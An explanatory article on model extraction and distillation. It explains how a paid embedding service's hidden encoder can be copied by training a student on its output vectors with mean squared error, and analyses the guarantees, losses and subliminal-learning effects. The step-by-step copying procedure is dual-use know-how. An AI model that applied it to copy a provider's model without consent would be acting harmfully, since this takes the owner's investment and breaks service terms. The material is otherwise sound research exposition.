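# Copying a hidden model by regressing on its embedding outputs with mean squared error

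## Hidden models, embeddings and the squared-error recipe

An encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a sentence, photograph or sound clip, into a fixed-length list of real numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give similar inputs nearby embeddings. Several companies sell embeddings over the internet but keep the encoder secret. Anyone who collects enough inputs and their embeddings can train a second model to return nearly the same embeddings, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

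The hidden model is the teacher in this procedure and the new model is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, whether or not the teacher's owner agrees. Model extraction means copying a model through queries without the owner's consent, either by distillation or by working out its internal parameters. Security researchers often call the teacher the victim and the student a surrogate, a thief or a stolen model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target model" and "substitute model".

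### What an encoder does and why its owner hides it

Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 is a recent encoder with a public design (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes one vector per token. The model then averages those vectors, passes the average through a linear layer and rescales the result to length one. The output dimension, or number of coordinates in the final vector, is 768.

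A single embedding is of little use, because the information lies in its distance from other embeddings. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists search, clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification among the common uses. To build a search engine, a customer embeds every document once and stores the vectors, then embeds each query and returns the documents whose vectors make the smallest angle with the query's vector. To build a classifier, the customer trains a small model on the embeddings of labelled examples. Researchers call such uses downstream tasks. None of them requires the encoder's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

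Providers can therefore sell the vectors alone. OpenAI returns 1,536 coordinates from its smaller current model and 3,072 from its larger one, and bills by the token. It estimates in its guide that a dollar buys embeddings for about 62,500 pages of text from the smaller model. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 also returns 3,072 coordinates, and accepts images, audio and video as well as text (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). Cohere priced the faster of its two new models at $0.08 per million tokens in its announcement *Embed 5* (30 September 2026).

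Owners usually keep their encoders secret to protect their investment and prevent misuse. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, point to the data and computation needed for training, and to the risk that a public encoder would help people make deepfakes. They cite OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of its language models GPT and GPT-2 but to offer GPT-3 only as a service. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) notes that the search for a good architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run. A provider that recovers these costs by charging for each query loses income once a customer has a working copy. However, Google lets anyone download EmbeddingGemma 2, and Cohere offers private deployments alongside its public service.

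### The copying procedure

*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) presents the procedure as a short loop. The version below separates collecting the vectors from training the copy.

1. **Choose inputs.** The copier gathers sentences or images. They need no labels, and they need not resemble the teacher's training data.
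2. **Collect vectors.** The copier sends each input to the service and stores the vector that comes back. The number of inputs sent is the query budget.
3. **Run the student.** The student computes its own vector for an input from the stored set.
4. **Compute the loss.** A loss function reduces the difference between the student's vector and the teacher's to a single number.
5. **Update the weights.** The training program works out how the loss would change with each of the student's weights (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

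Training repeats the last three steps over the stored pairs, often many times. The service charges only for the vectors, so a copier with a small budget can still train for a long time.

Liu and colleagues get more training examples from the same number of queries. They flip, recolour or grey out each image but send only the original to the teacher, then train the student to return the original's vector for the altered versions too. This works because the teacher encoders were trained contrastively, to pull the vectors of matching inputs together and push those of non-matching inputs apart. An image and its altered version count as a match in that training, so the teacher would have returned nearly the same vector for both.

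The copier does not need to know the teacher's architecture. Liu and colleagues suggest picking a powerful network for the student. But the squared error subtracts one embedding from the other, so both must have the same number of coordinates. If the student's output dimension differs from the teacher's, the student needs an extra learned layer to convert between them (*Giga-Embeddings*, 2026).

### Mean squared error

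For a teacher's vector t and a student's vector s, each with d coordinates, the mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = [(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + … + (s_d − t_d)²] / d

and the training program averages this quantity over many inputs. Suppose the teacher returns (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) and the student returns (0.8, 0.0, 0.6). The differences are 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2. Their squares are 0.04, 0.00 and 0.04, which add up to 0.08, and dividing by three gives an MSE of about 0.027.

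The gradient of the mean squared error with respect to each student coordinate is 2(sᵢ − tᵢ)/d, which here gives about 0.13, 0 and −0.13. A step against the gradient lowers the student's first coordinate, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third, so the error in each coordinate determines the direction and size of its correction. Because the errors are squared, an error of 0.2 in a coordinate adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1.

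Both vectors in the example have length one, as OpenAI's embeddings do. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine here is 0.96, so the squared distance is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08, as before. A cosine loss, which penalises only the angle, is therefore proportional to MSE for vectors of length one.

Papers differ in whether they divide the squared error by the number of coordinates. Schechter Vera and colleagues, for example, sum the squared differences and average only over inputs. This choice rescales the loss without changing which student minimises it, but it makes raw loss values hard to compare across papers. A squared distance of 0.08 gives an MSE of 0.027 with three coordinates and about 0.0001 with 768.

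### What a copy can match

A copy can resemble the original in task performance, outputs or weights. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish these goals for classifiers, and the distinctions also apply to encoders.

Task accuracy is the easiest goal. The copy has to be right about as often as the teacher, but it may make different mistakes. The common test for encoders is linear evaluation, in which the tester freezes the encoder, trains a single linear layer on its embeddings for a downstream task, and reports that layer's accuracy on new examples. The usual score for search is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the relevance of the returned results, gives less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100 on the scale many papers use. Shanbhogue and colleagues report an nDCG of 68.8 over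 the first ten results for Gemini Embedding 2 on Vatex, a test of finding videos from text descriptions.

Fidelity is agreement with the teacher's outputs, including its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues measure it over a chosen distribution of inputs, and call a copy "functionally equivalent" only if it agrees with the teacher on every possible input. MSE on fresh inputs directly measures an encoder's fidelity, while linear evaluation and nDCG can be high even when fidelity is low. For example, applying the same rotation to all of an encoder's vectors would preserve every distance between them and every search ranking, yet the MSE against the original vectors could be large. This matters when one model searches vectors produced by another. Cohere's two Embed 5 models share one embedding space, so a customer can store documents with one and search them with the other. A student can search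 a database of the teacher's vectors in the same way only if it reproduces their coordinates.

In the worst case, it is infeasible to match a hidden model on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks return a non-zero value on only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that a copier may need an enormous number of queries to find those inputs. If each input feature can take 256 values, as a pixel can, and the non-zero region depends on four features, finding it takes on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about four billion. This result rules out a general guarantee of functional equivalence, but the networks are built to be hard to copy, so it doesn't show how closely a student can match an ordinary encoder on ordinary inputs.

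Nobody can recover the exact weights of many common networks from outputs alone, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a neuron that multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and then multiplies by 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. Replacing those weights with 4 and 1.5 gives the same output for this and every other input. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks up to such rescaling and reordering, but they used a direct calculation that needed very precise outputs. Regression on embeddings aims instead to match the teacher's vectors, which a student can do closely with entirely different weights or a different architecture.

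### Compression with the owner's consent

Companies use the same procedure on their own models to make them smaller and cheaper to run. *EmbedDistill* (Kim, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) proposed matching a large search model's embeddings directly, whereas earlier methods had used only its relevance scores for query-document pairs. EmbeddingGemma 2 builds on that work. Its teacher is Gemini Embedding 2, and its distillation loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors. Because the teacher's vectors were longer than the student's, Google's engineers truncated them, which Gemini Embedding 2 is designed to allow.

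Most of the training in that project used distillation. It was almost the only loss during a first stage of about 300 billion tokens and the only one during a second stage of about 2 trillion. For the last 600 billion or so, the engineers replaced it with a contrastive loss because they judged that the teacher's arrangement of vectors was not the best one for the smaller model. In a side experiment, further distillation raised the model's score on a benchmark of image, video and document tasks only from 52.27 to 52.28, while the contrastive stage raised it to 55.46. That stage also introduced more specialised training data, so the change of loss may not explain the whole gain.

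An outsider copying a teacher model lacks some of its owner's advantages, such as access to the teacher's weights and training data and unlimited outputs from it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) identifies the distillation methods that still work without these advantages, which are the ones that use only the teacher's outputs and train the student after the teacher is finished. Matching embeddings with squared error meets both conditions.

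### History

The method predates the market for embeddings. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones. They used a squared-error loss to train the student to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts to probabilities. The conversion loses information. For example, scores of (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) yield identical probabilities. On a speech-recognition benchmark, a shallow network trained on the correct labels had an error rate of 23.1%. A similar network trained on the combined logits of nine deep networks had an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.5% for the nine-network teacher. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled data for the teacher to score.

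Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for all classes, including the wrong ones, after a "temperature" setting had made those probabilities more even. The probabilities for wrong classes are informative. For example, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than its chance of being a carrot. They also showed that at high temperatures their method reduces to squared-error matching of logits, provided the logits for each example average zero.

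On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 with distillation, close to the teacher's 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they tuned one parameter on the test set, the student still recognised 98.6% of its 3s. The student had learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the teacher's scores on images of other digits.

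In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models behind paid services. Their simplest case was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of d inputs plus a constant and converts it to a probability. Undoing the conversion turns each answer into a linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the d weights and the constant. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit classifier exactly with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. When a service returned only class labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, an early measure of how much real-valued outputs reveal about a model.

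The first papers on stealing encoders came out in 2022. Liu and colleagues used the distance between vectors as their loss and tested their method on a paid service and public encoders. *Can't Steal?* (2022) argued that encoders are easier to steal than classifiers because an embedding holds richer information than a label or class probabilities, and proposed a contrastive loss instead of matching embeddings directly. Dziedzic and colleagues compared MSE with contrastive and other losses on the same teachers, and found that students could come close to the teachers' performance on downstream tasks.

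## The mathematical argument: what a small squared error guarantees

The argument for copying by regression rests on a fact about averages: if numbers are never negative, their average can be zero only when almost all of them are zero. Let f(x) be the teacher's vector for an input x and s(x) the student's. Their difference, e(x) = s(x) − f(x), is the error vector, and ‖e(x)‖ is its length. The copier draws inputs from some query distribution, such as sentences from news sites, and trains the student to lower the expected loss

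L = E‖s(x) − f(x)‖²

where E is the average over that distribution. L equals the MSE multiplied by the number of coordinates, so a tiny MSE can hide a sizeable error.

### When the loss reaches zero

Suppose the teacher always returns exactly f(x); noisy answers need a separate calculation. The loss L is then zero only if the student's vector equals the teacher's "almost everywhere", meaning for every input except perhaps a set with total probability zero. So any student with zero loss, whatever its architecture or weights, is a copy of the teacher on the query distribution.

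In practice, training doesn't reach zero loss, but a small loss L still limits how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with an error longer than a is at most L/a². If L is 0.01, at most 4% of inputs have an error longer than 0.5, and at most 25% have one longer than 0.2.

These statements concern the whole query distribution, but training lowers the average squared error over the stored pairs. A student with enough weights could memorise those pairs and do badly on everything else. The copier can detect this by keeping some pairs out of training and measuring the squared error on them.

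Training may also fail to find a zero-loss student where one exists. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) measured how often distilled classifiers chose the same class as their teachers. When distillation used 50,000 synthetic images, a student with the same capacity as its teacher agreed with it on only 95% of the distillation images. On test images, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest distillation set. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement never reached 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. Agreement is a harsher test than squared error in one respect, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

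### Inputs unlike the queries

Zero expected loss does not constrain the student's outputs on inputs that the query distribution never produces. If all the queries are in English, a student can have zero expected loss and still return the same useless vector for every Japanese sentence.

The guarantee can weaken when the copy's users send inputs from a different distribution than the queries. If no input is more than c times as likely among the users' inputs as it was among the queries, the copy's expected squared error on the users' inputs is at most c times L, its expected squared error on the query distribution. For example, if L is 0.01 and c is 5, the error is at most 0.05. If the users send inputs that could never have appeared among the queries, no finite c exists and there is no guarantee.

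Under a strong assumption about the teacher, matching its outputs on the queries can guarantee a match on every other input. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) studies a linear teacher, which computes a weighted sum of d input features. Because the d weights are the only unknowns, distillation recovers them exactly from at least d training examples, even if the student has many layers. A neural encoder is far less constrained, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its architecture and training as well as on the queries.

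The average error can also be small even when the copy fails on inputs very close to familiar ones. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes images that a teacher and its student classify alike until a small, deliberately chosen change makes them disagree. In another case, both models still chose the same digit but with very different confidence. Such altered images are rare or absent among ordinary queries, so they barely affect L.

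### From vector errors to classification and search errors

A small vector error is useful to the copier only if it leads to small errors in downstream tasks. The simplest case is a linear classifier that someone has already trained on the teacher's embeddings. It scores a vector v as w·v + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Replacing the teacher's vector with the student's changes the score by w·e(x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

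|w·e(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖e(x)‖

If w has length 5 and the error has length 0.1, the score moves by at most 0.5. Every input whose score was more than 0.5 from the decision threshold keeps its label.

The bound is weaker for tasks that depend on fine distinctions. If two classes differ by only 0.02 along one direction, a classifier needs a weight vector of length 50 to put their scores one unit apart. An embedding error of 0.1 could then move a score by 5. The bound does not account for retraining the classifier on the student's own vectors, which may correct some of these errors.

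For search, the relevant quantity is the similarity of two inputs x and y, which for unit-length vectors is their dot product. The student's similarity differs from the teacher's by

s(x)·s(y) − f(x)·f(y) = e(x)·s(y) + f(x)·e(y)

Since s(y) and f(x) have length one, each term on the right is at most the length of the error it contains. The similarity therefore changes by at most ‖e(x)‖ + ‖e(y)‖.

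The lowest average error length that Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) reached in *LEAF* for a small text-search student was about 0.3. At that length, the cosine between the student's vector and the teacher's is 1 − 0.3²/2 = 0.955, an angle of about 17 degrees. If two inputs each have this error, the bound on the change in their similarity is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. A student can nearly reach this bound. If it turns the two vectors 17 degrees each, away from each other, a similarity of 0.30 becomes −0.30.

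Search with such students nevertheless works well, so the worst case cannot be typical. One reason is that errors can point in many directions when vectors have many coordinates. If each error is random except that it keeps the vector at length one, the student's vector is 0.955 times the teacher's plus a random part about 0.30 long. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. The similarity between two student vectors is therefore about 0.91 times the similarity between the corresponding teacher vectors, plus or minus roughly 0.015. Multiplying all similarities by 0.91 leaves every ranking unchanged, so only documents with nearly equal similarities are likely to change places.

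Real errors are not random in this way. A teacher's vectors may vary mainly in far fewer than 768 directions, and errors concentrated in those directions would do more harm. But similar documents may have similar errors, which partly cancel when a search engine compares the documents. The calculation shows how a student with sizeable errors can search well, but finding out whether a particular student does requires measurement.

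The guarantee is stronger when the database holds the teacher's document vectors and only the queries go through the student, as Vujanic and Rückstieß recommend. For a query q and documents a and b, the gap between the two documents' scores changes by e(q)·(f(a) − f(b)). This is at most the length of the query's error times the distance between the documents' vectors. Two documents with a cosine of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart, so a query error of length 0.3 changes the gap by at most about 0.13.

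Vujanic and Rückstieß also plotted search performance against average error for versions of the student saved during training. From the trend, they hypothesised that the student's performance would become indistinguishable from the teacher's before the error reached zero. They call the tolerable error the system's "robustness margin" and credit it for their method's success.

In *EmbedDistill*, Kim and colleagues proved a bound on search loss itself. For embeddings of length at most one, the student's expected loss on new query-document pairs exceeds the teacher's by no more than the sum of several terms. Two of these are twice the average error length on the training queries and twice the average error length on the training documents. A small squared error keeps both small, because the average error length is never more than the square root of the average squared length. Another term allows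 for the limited amount of training data. The rest depend only on the teacher, mainly on how far its relevance predictions are from the correct labels, and they remain even if the student is a perfect copy and the true gap is zero. The bound is therefore a reason to reduce embedding errors, but it cannot predict how much worse a given student will be.

### Squared error and cosine loss

For unit-length vectors s and t separated by an angle θ, ‖s − t‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖t‖² − 2 s·t = 2(1 − cos θ). The usual cosine loss, 1 − cos θ, is half of this, so the two losses have the same minimiser and their gradients differ only by a constant factor, which a change of learning rate can offset. If a study finds one loss much better than the other on unit-length outputs, something else probably differed between the experiments.

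The equivalence fails when lengths vary. Jo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *LM-SPT*, separate the squared distance into a length part and a direction part:

‖s − t‖² = (‖t‖ − ‖s‖)² + 2‖t‖‖s‖(1 − cos θ)

Cosine loss ignores differences in length. If the teacher returns t = (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) and the student returns (1.2, 0.0, 1.6), the cosine loss is zero but the squared distance is 1. This does not affect a search engine that compares only angles, but a linear classifier with weights w would give the student's vector a score that is wrong by w·t.

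### Shrinkage: what the student learns when it cannot match everything

A student may be unable to match the teacher exactly because it has too few coordinates or weights, or because it discards information that the teacher uses. When it discards information, minimizing squared error leads it to average the teacher's outputs over the inputs it can't distinguish. For example, a student that ignores word order must return the same vector for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". If the teacher returns (0.6, 0.8) for the first sentence and (0.6, −0.8) for the second, and the sentences are equally common, the student minimizes expected squared error by returning the mean of the two vectors, (0.6, 0).

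The same thing happens in general. Let Z stand for the information about the input that the student retains, and let m be the average of the teacher's vectors over all inputs with the same Z. For any answer c that the student might give,

E[‖c − f(x)‖² | Z] = ‖c − m‖² + E[‖f(x) − m‖² | Z]

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is zero when c equals m. The best student therefore returns m, the conditional mean.

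Averages vary less than the things they average. The law of total variance makes this exact:

variance of the teacher's vectors = variance of the conditional means + average variance around those means

The first term on the right is the variance of the best student's vectors, and the second is the student's remaining squared error. The best student's vectors therefore have less variance than the teacher's, by an amount equal to that error. In the word-order example, the teacher's variance is 0.64, the student's is zero and the loss is 0.64. If a teacher's vectors have a total variance of 0.80 and the best possible loss is 0.09, the best student's vectors have a variance of 0.71.

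Rescaling the student's output to length one does not restore the lost distinction. With that constraint, the best output is the unit vector in the direction of the mean. In the example this is (1, 0), which has the right length but is still the same for both sentences.

Jo and colleagues prove that the student with the lowest MSE varies no more than the teacher in any direction, and strictly less in any direction where its internal representation does not fully determine the teacher's output. They were studying a system that turns speech into discrete tokens for a language model, and what its encoder loses when it learns by matching a teacher's vectors. The proof assumes an ideally trained student but makes no assumption about the shape of the teacher's distribution. Because cosine loss and MSE agree when the vectors' lengths match, they extend their analysis to cosine loss.

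One proposed alternative generates new speech from the tokens, passes it through the teacher and compares the resulting vectors with the teacher's vectors for the original recording. This method kept the spread almost intact, with a median ratio of original to regenerated variance of 0.985 across 1,280 directions. However, matching the overall spread is weaker than matching each input, because a student that returned all the teacher's vectors for the wrong inputs would have exactly the right spread. Someone who receives only vectors also cannot use this method, since training has to send gradients back through the teacher.

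Shrinkage affects some directions more than others. If the teacher's vectors have a variance of only 0.001 in some direction, a student that always predicts the mean in that direction adds just 0.001 to its loss. A student with limited capacity will therefore tend to fit the directions with more variance. A downstream task may still depend on the low-variance direction, and its classifier would then need the long weight vector that makes the error bound weak.

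One response is to weight directions unequally. Minimising MSE is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian distribution around the student's prediction with the same fixed variance in every direction. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) learns those variances during training instead. In its experiments, the MSE loss reached its minimum within about 40 passes through the data, but students trained with it did worse on downstream tasks. Those students learned from several teachers at once, so the result is only weak evidence about copying a single teacher.

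### The unsquared length

Vujanic and Rückstieß minimise the average of ‖e(x)‖, without squaring it. A perfect copy has zero loss either way, but when the student can't match the teacher exactly, the two losses can have different minimisers. If the student must give the same output for several inputs, the unsquared loss is smallest at the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the teacher's vectors. In one dimension this is the ordinary median. For teacher values of 0, 0 and 0.9, the mean, 0.3, minimises the squared error, while the median, 0, minimises the unsquared loss.

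The difference comes from the gradients. Under squared error, an error of 0.9 produces a gradient nine times as large as an error of 0.1. Under the unsquared loss, the two gradients are the same size, and only the direction of the error matters. A single bad answer can shift a mean arbitrarily far, whereas a spatial median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half the answers are corrupt. This robustness is a drawback when the unusual answer is correct, for example when a word has a rare second meaning. Papers use the name "L2" for both losses, so only the formula shows which one was used to train the student.

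### Contrastive losses

Squared error tells the student where each vector should be. A contrastive loss tells it which vectors should be closer to each other than to the rest. The common InfoNCE loss for input i is

−log [exp(sᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·tⱼ/τ)]

where tᵢ is the matching vector, the sum runs over all candidates j, including the match, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The loss falls as the similarity to the match rises above the other similarities.

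If all the vectors in this formula come from the student, the loss cannot determine their absolute position, because rotating them all together changes no dot product. Using the teacher's vectors as the candidates fixes the coordinates, but the student vector with the lowest loss may still differ from the teacher's. Suppose the match is (1, 0) and the only other candidate is (0.8, 0.6). Copying the match exactly gives similarities of 1 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2. The unit vector (0.32, −0.95) gives similarities of about 0.32 and −0.32, a gap of 0.63, so its loss is lower, even though its cosine with the match is only 0.32. With many candidates spread in all directions, their effects partly cancel, so the distortion depends on which other examples are in the batch.

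Adding a direct matching term counteracts this. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) uses a contrastive loss in which the student's vector must match the teacher's embedding of the same item. It also adds an equally weighted cosine loss between those two vectors.

For its smallest model, *Giga-Embeddings* instead copies only the relations between the teacher's vectors. For each query, the training program computes the teacher's similarity to every candidate document and converts these similarities to probabilities. It does the same for the student and penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities, alongside an ordinary contrastive loss. The teacher and student can therefore have different output dimensions. The student's probabilities stay the same if all its vectors are rotated together, or if a constant is added to all the similarities for a query. For example, similarities of 0.9,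 0.7 and 0.5 yield the same probabilities as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There is therefore no reason to expect the student to be able to search a database of the teacher's vectors.

Direct matching also gets more information from each example, because every coordinate of the teacher's vector is a target. Vujanic and Rückstieß think this is why their student trained well with batches of 32 texts. They cite contrastive methods that use batches of 2,048 and 32,768.

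### Squared error and KL divergence on logits

A service that returns probabilities offers the copier another option. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's probabilities p_T:

KL = Σ p_T log(p_T/p_S)

The sum runs over all classes, or over all possible next tokens for a language model, and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The alternative is squared error on the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. This is similar to copying embeddings, because logits are also a vector of real numbers and most classifiers compute them as a linear function of their final embedding.

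Hinton and colleagues showed that the KL loss and MSE on logits coincide at high temperature if the logits average zero. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) removed that assumption. As the temperature grows, the KL loss approaches half the variance, across classes, of the differences between the student's and teacher's logits, up to a constant. MSE equals that variance plus the square of the mean difference. If every student logit is 10 higher than the teacher's, the MSE is 100 but the KL loss is zero, because the probabilities are identical. At temperatures near zero, the KL loss depends only on whether the two models choose the same class.

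Their experiments compared students' accuracy on the correct labels. The KL column shows the best of the temperatures they tried.

| Test | Trained on labels only | KL | MSE on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 72.68% | 75.51% | 75.54% |
| ImageNet (large image collection) | 76.28% | 77.52% | 75.84% |
| CIFAR-100, poorly trained teacher | – | 52.07% | 49.20% |

On CIFAR-100 with a good teacher, MSE equalled or beat every KL setting for all five student networks, usually by a small margin. It also brought the students' logits closer to the teacher's. One would expect a more faithful copy to produce the result seen with the poor teacher, since that teacher was right on only 54% of its own training images. The ImageNet result is harder to explain this way, and Kim, Oh and colleagues suggest that matching logits may not suit large-scale tasks.

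The trade-off is sharper for language models because they assign a logit to every token in a large vocabulary. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.0023% of the probabilities from a GPT-2 teacher were above 0.01. Converting logits to probabilities hides most of the differences among the remaining tokens. For example, logits of (−1, −4, 4) and (1, −9, 6) give nearly the same probabilities. Plain MSE on the logits keeps those differences, but it also penalises a constant shift in all the logits, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. The paper's loss compares differences between pairs of logits, so a constant shift cancels.

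They distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher into a student with 0.1 billion parameters and scored the students' answers by their overlap with reference answers. The teacher averaged 22.99. The student trained with plain MSE on the logits averaged 8.63, against 16.68 for KL. Weighting each token's squared error by the student's own probability for that token raised the average to 20.39, and the new loss reached 20.65. Most of plain MSE's shortfall therefore came from giving equal weight to the many improbable tokens. But the weighted version was unreliable. On school mathematics problems, with another pair of models and only 1,000 training examples, it scored zero, while KL scored 24%.

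Neither objection applies directly to embeddings. Adding the same number to every coordinate of an embedding changes its angle to other vectors, so MSE should penalise it. Embeddings also have no counterpart to the thousands of tokens to which a language model assigns almost no probability, although some coordinates may matter little for a given task.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose logits are dot products between an input's embedding and a vector for each class. When the logits are centred to average zero, the expected squared distance between two models' logits is at least twice their KL divergence, so a small logit error guarantees similar probabilities. The converse guarantee is weak. If no class ever has a probability below p, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log p)²/p times the KL divergence.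 For p = 0.001 that factor is about 190,000, so even a very small KL divergence allows large differences in logits.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier can extract a concept from the teacher's embeddings and the logit error is small, another linear classifier can extract nearly the same concept from the student's. The student's embeddings may still differ from the teacher's by a linear transformation. Regressing on the embeddings directly removes this ambiguity.

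In a test with two-dimensional artificial data, students trained with KL and students trained with squared logit error both classified 99.9% of examples correctly. On a scale where 1 means a student's embeddings are an exact linear transformation of the teacher's, the KL students scored 0.58 and the squared-error students 0.999. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 0.52 and 0.76.

They also trained teachers whose embeddings encoded both the species of a bird in a picture and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. Linear classifiers on the KL students' embeddings recovered the attribute barely more often than chance (about 3%). When students were trained with a loss based on the absolute differences between logits, classifiers on their embeddings came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. But the KL students were better at naming the species, so KL was the better choice for a copier who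 wanted only the labels.

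## Teacher and student with the same starting weights

A student can closely match the teacher's outputs with completely different weights. But if the student starts from the weights the teacher had before its own training, matching any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can then pick up abilities that don't appear in the copied outputs. A copier could start from the same weights as the teacher if the provider had built its encoder on a public model.

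### The one-step result

Write the shared starting weights as one long list θ, and suppose that training has moved the teacher to θ + D. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for a given query and at the weights θ. It has a row for each output coordinate and a column for each weight. If D is small, the teacher's output differs from the untrained student's by about J D. The squared error, halved to remove a factor of two, is then

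½‖J D‖²

and its gradient with respect to the student's weights is −JᵀJ D. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore moves the student by η JᵀJ D. To see whether this is toward the teacher, take the inner product of the direction JᵀJ D with D:

Dᵀ JᵀJ D = ‖J D‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if J D is zero, meaning the teacher's training left its output for this query unchanged. With a batch of queries, the student's step is an average of such steps, so the result still holds. The argument doesn't depend on what the queries are, so they can be random noise.

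An example with two weights shows how much this guarantees. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let both models start at (0, 0), and let the teacher move to (0.1, 0.2). For the query (1, −1), the teacher returns −0.1 and the student returns 0. The direction JᵀJ D is (−0.1, 0.1), and its inner product with D is 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student moves to (−0.05, 0.05), which reduces its distance from the teacher from 0.224 to 0.212. The student's output for this query now equals the teacher's, so further training on the query doesn't change the student's weights.

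However, the student's first weight has moved away from the teacher's. On the query (1, 0), where the teacher returns 0.1, the student's error has grown from 0.1 to 0.15, so a student's weights can get closer to the teacher's overall while its outputs get worse on some inputs.

If D came from one small gradient step by the teacher on some loss, the student's step will usually lower that loss too. D points downhill on the loss, and the student's step has a non-negative inner product with D, so to first order it cannot raise the loss. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which gave the effect its name. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, rederive the theorem for squared error by much the same argument as above.

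The proof assumes that both models have the same architecture and starting weights. Otherwise J D no longer describes the difference between their outputs. It also assumes that D and the step size are small, because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate when D is large, and a big enough step can overshoot the teacher. The proof covers only one step of plain gradient descent. Most engineers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, and this rescaling can make the inner product negative.

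### The digit experiment

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times and describe the design in full in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs are scores for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, using only the ten digit scores. The three spare outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers.

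The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on 60,000 images of random noise, learning to match only the teacher's three spare outputs. Its training data includes no digit images, labels or digit scores. Cloud and colleagues reported that such a student classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Kitkana and Arora's students averaged 55.3%, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

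*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a network with one hidden layer for the control with different starting weights. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, while students with different starting weights reached 9.5%. An untrained student scored 8.4%. A student whose hidden layer was frozen during training also scored 8.4%, which indicates that the transfer happens in the layers that both sets of outputs share.

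These students took hundreds of steps with Adam, well outside the theorem's conditions. At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the direction that improved the match on the spare outputs and the direction that would have improved digit classification. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was slightly positive on 78% of steps.

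Removing the shared component whenever the two directions agreed reduced accuracy to 10.1%, so the tiny agreement accounted for the whole effect. The loss on the spare outputs still fell as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher's outputs equally well on the same queries yet differ greatly in what else they can do.

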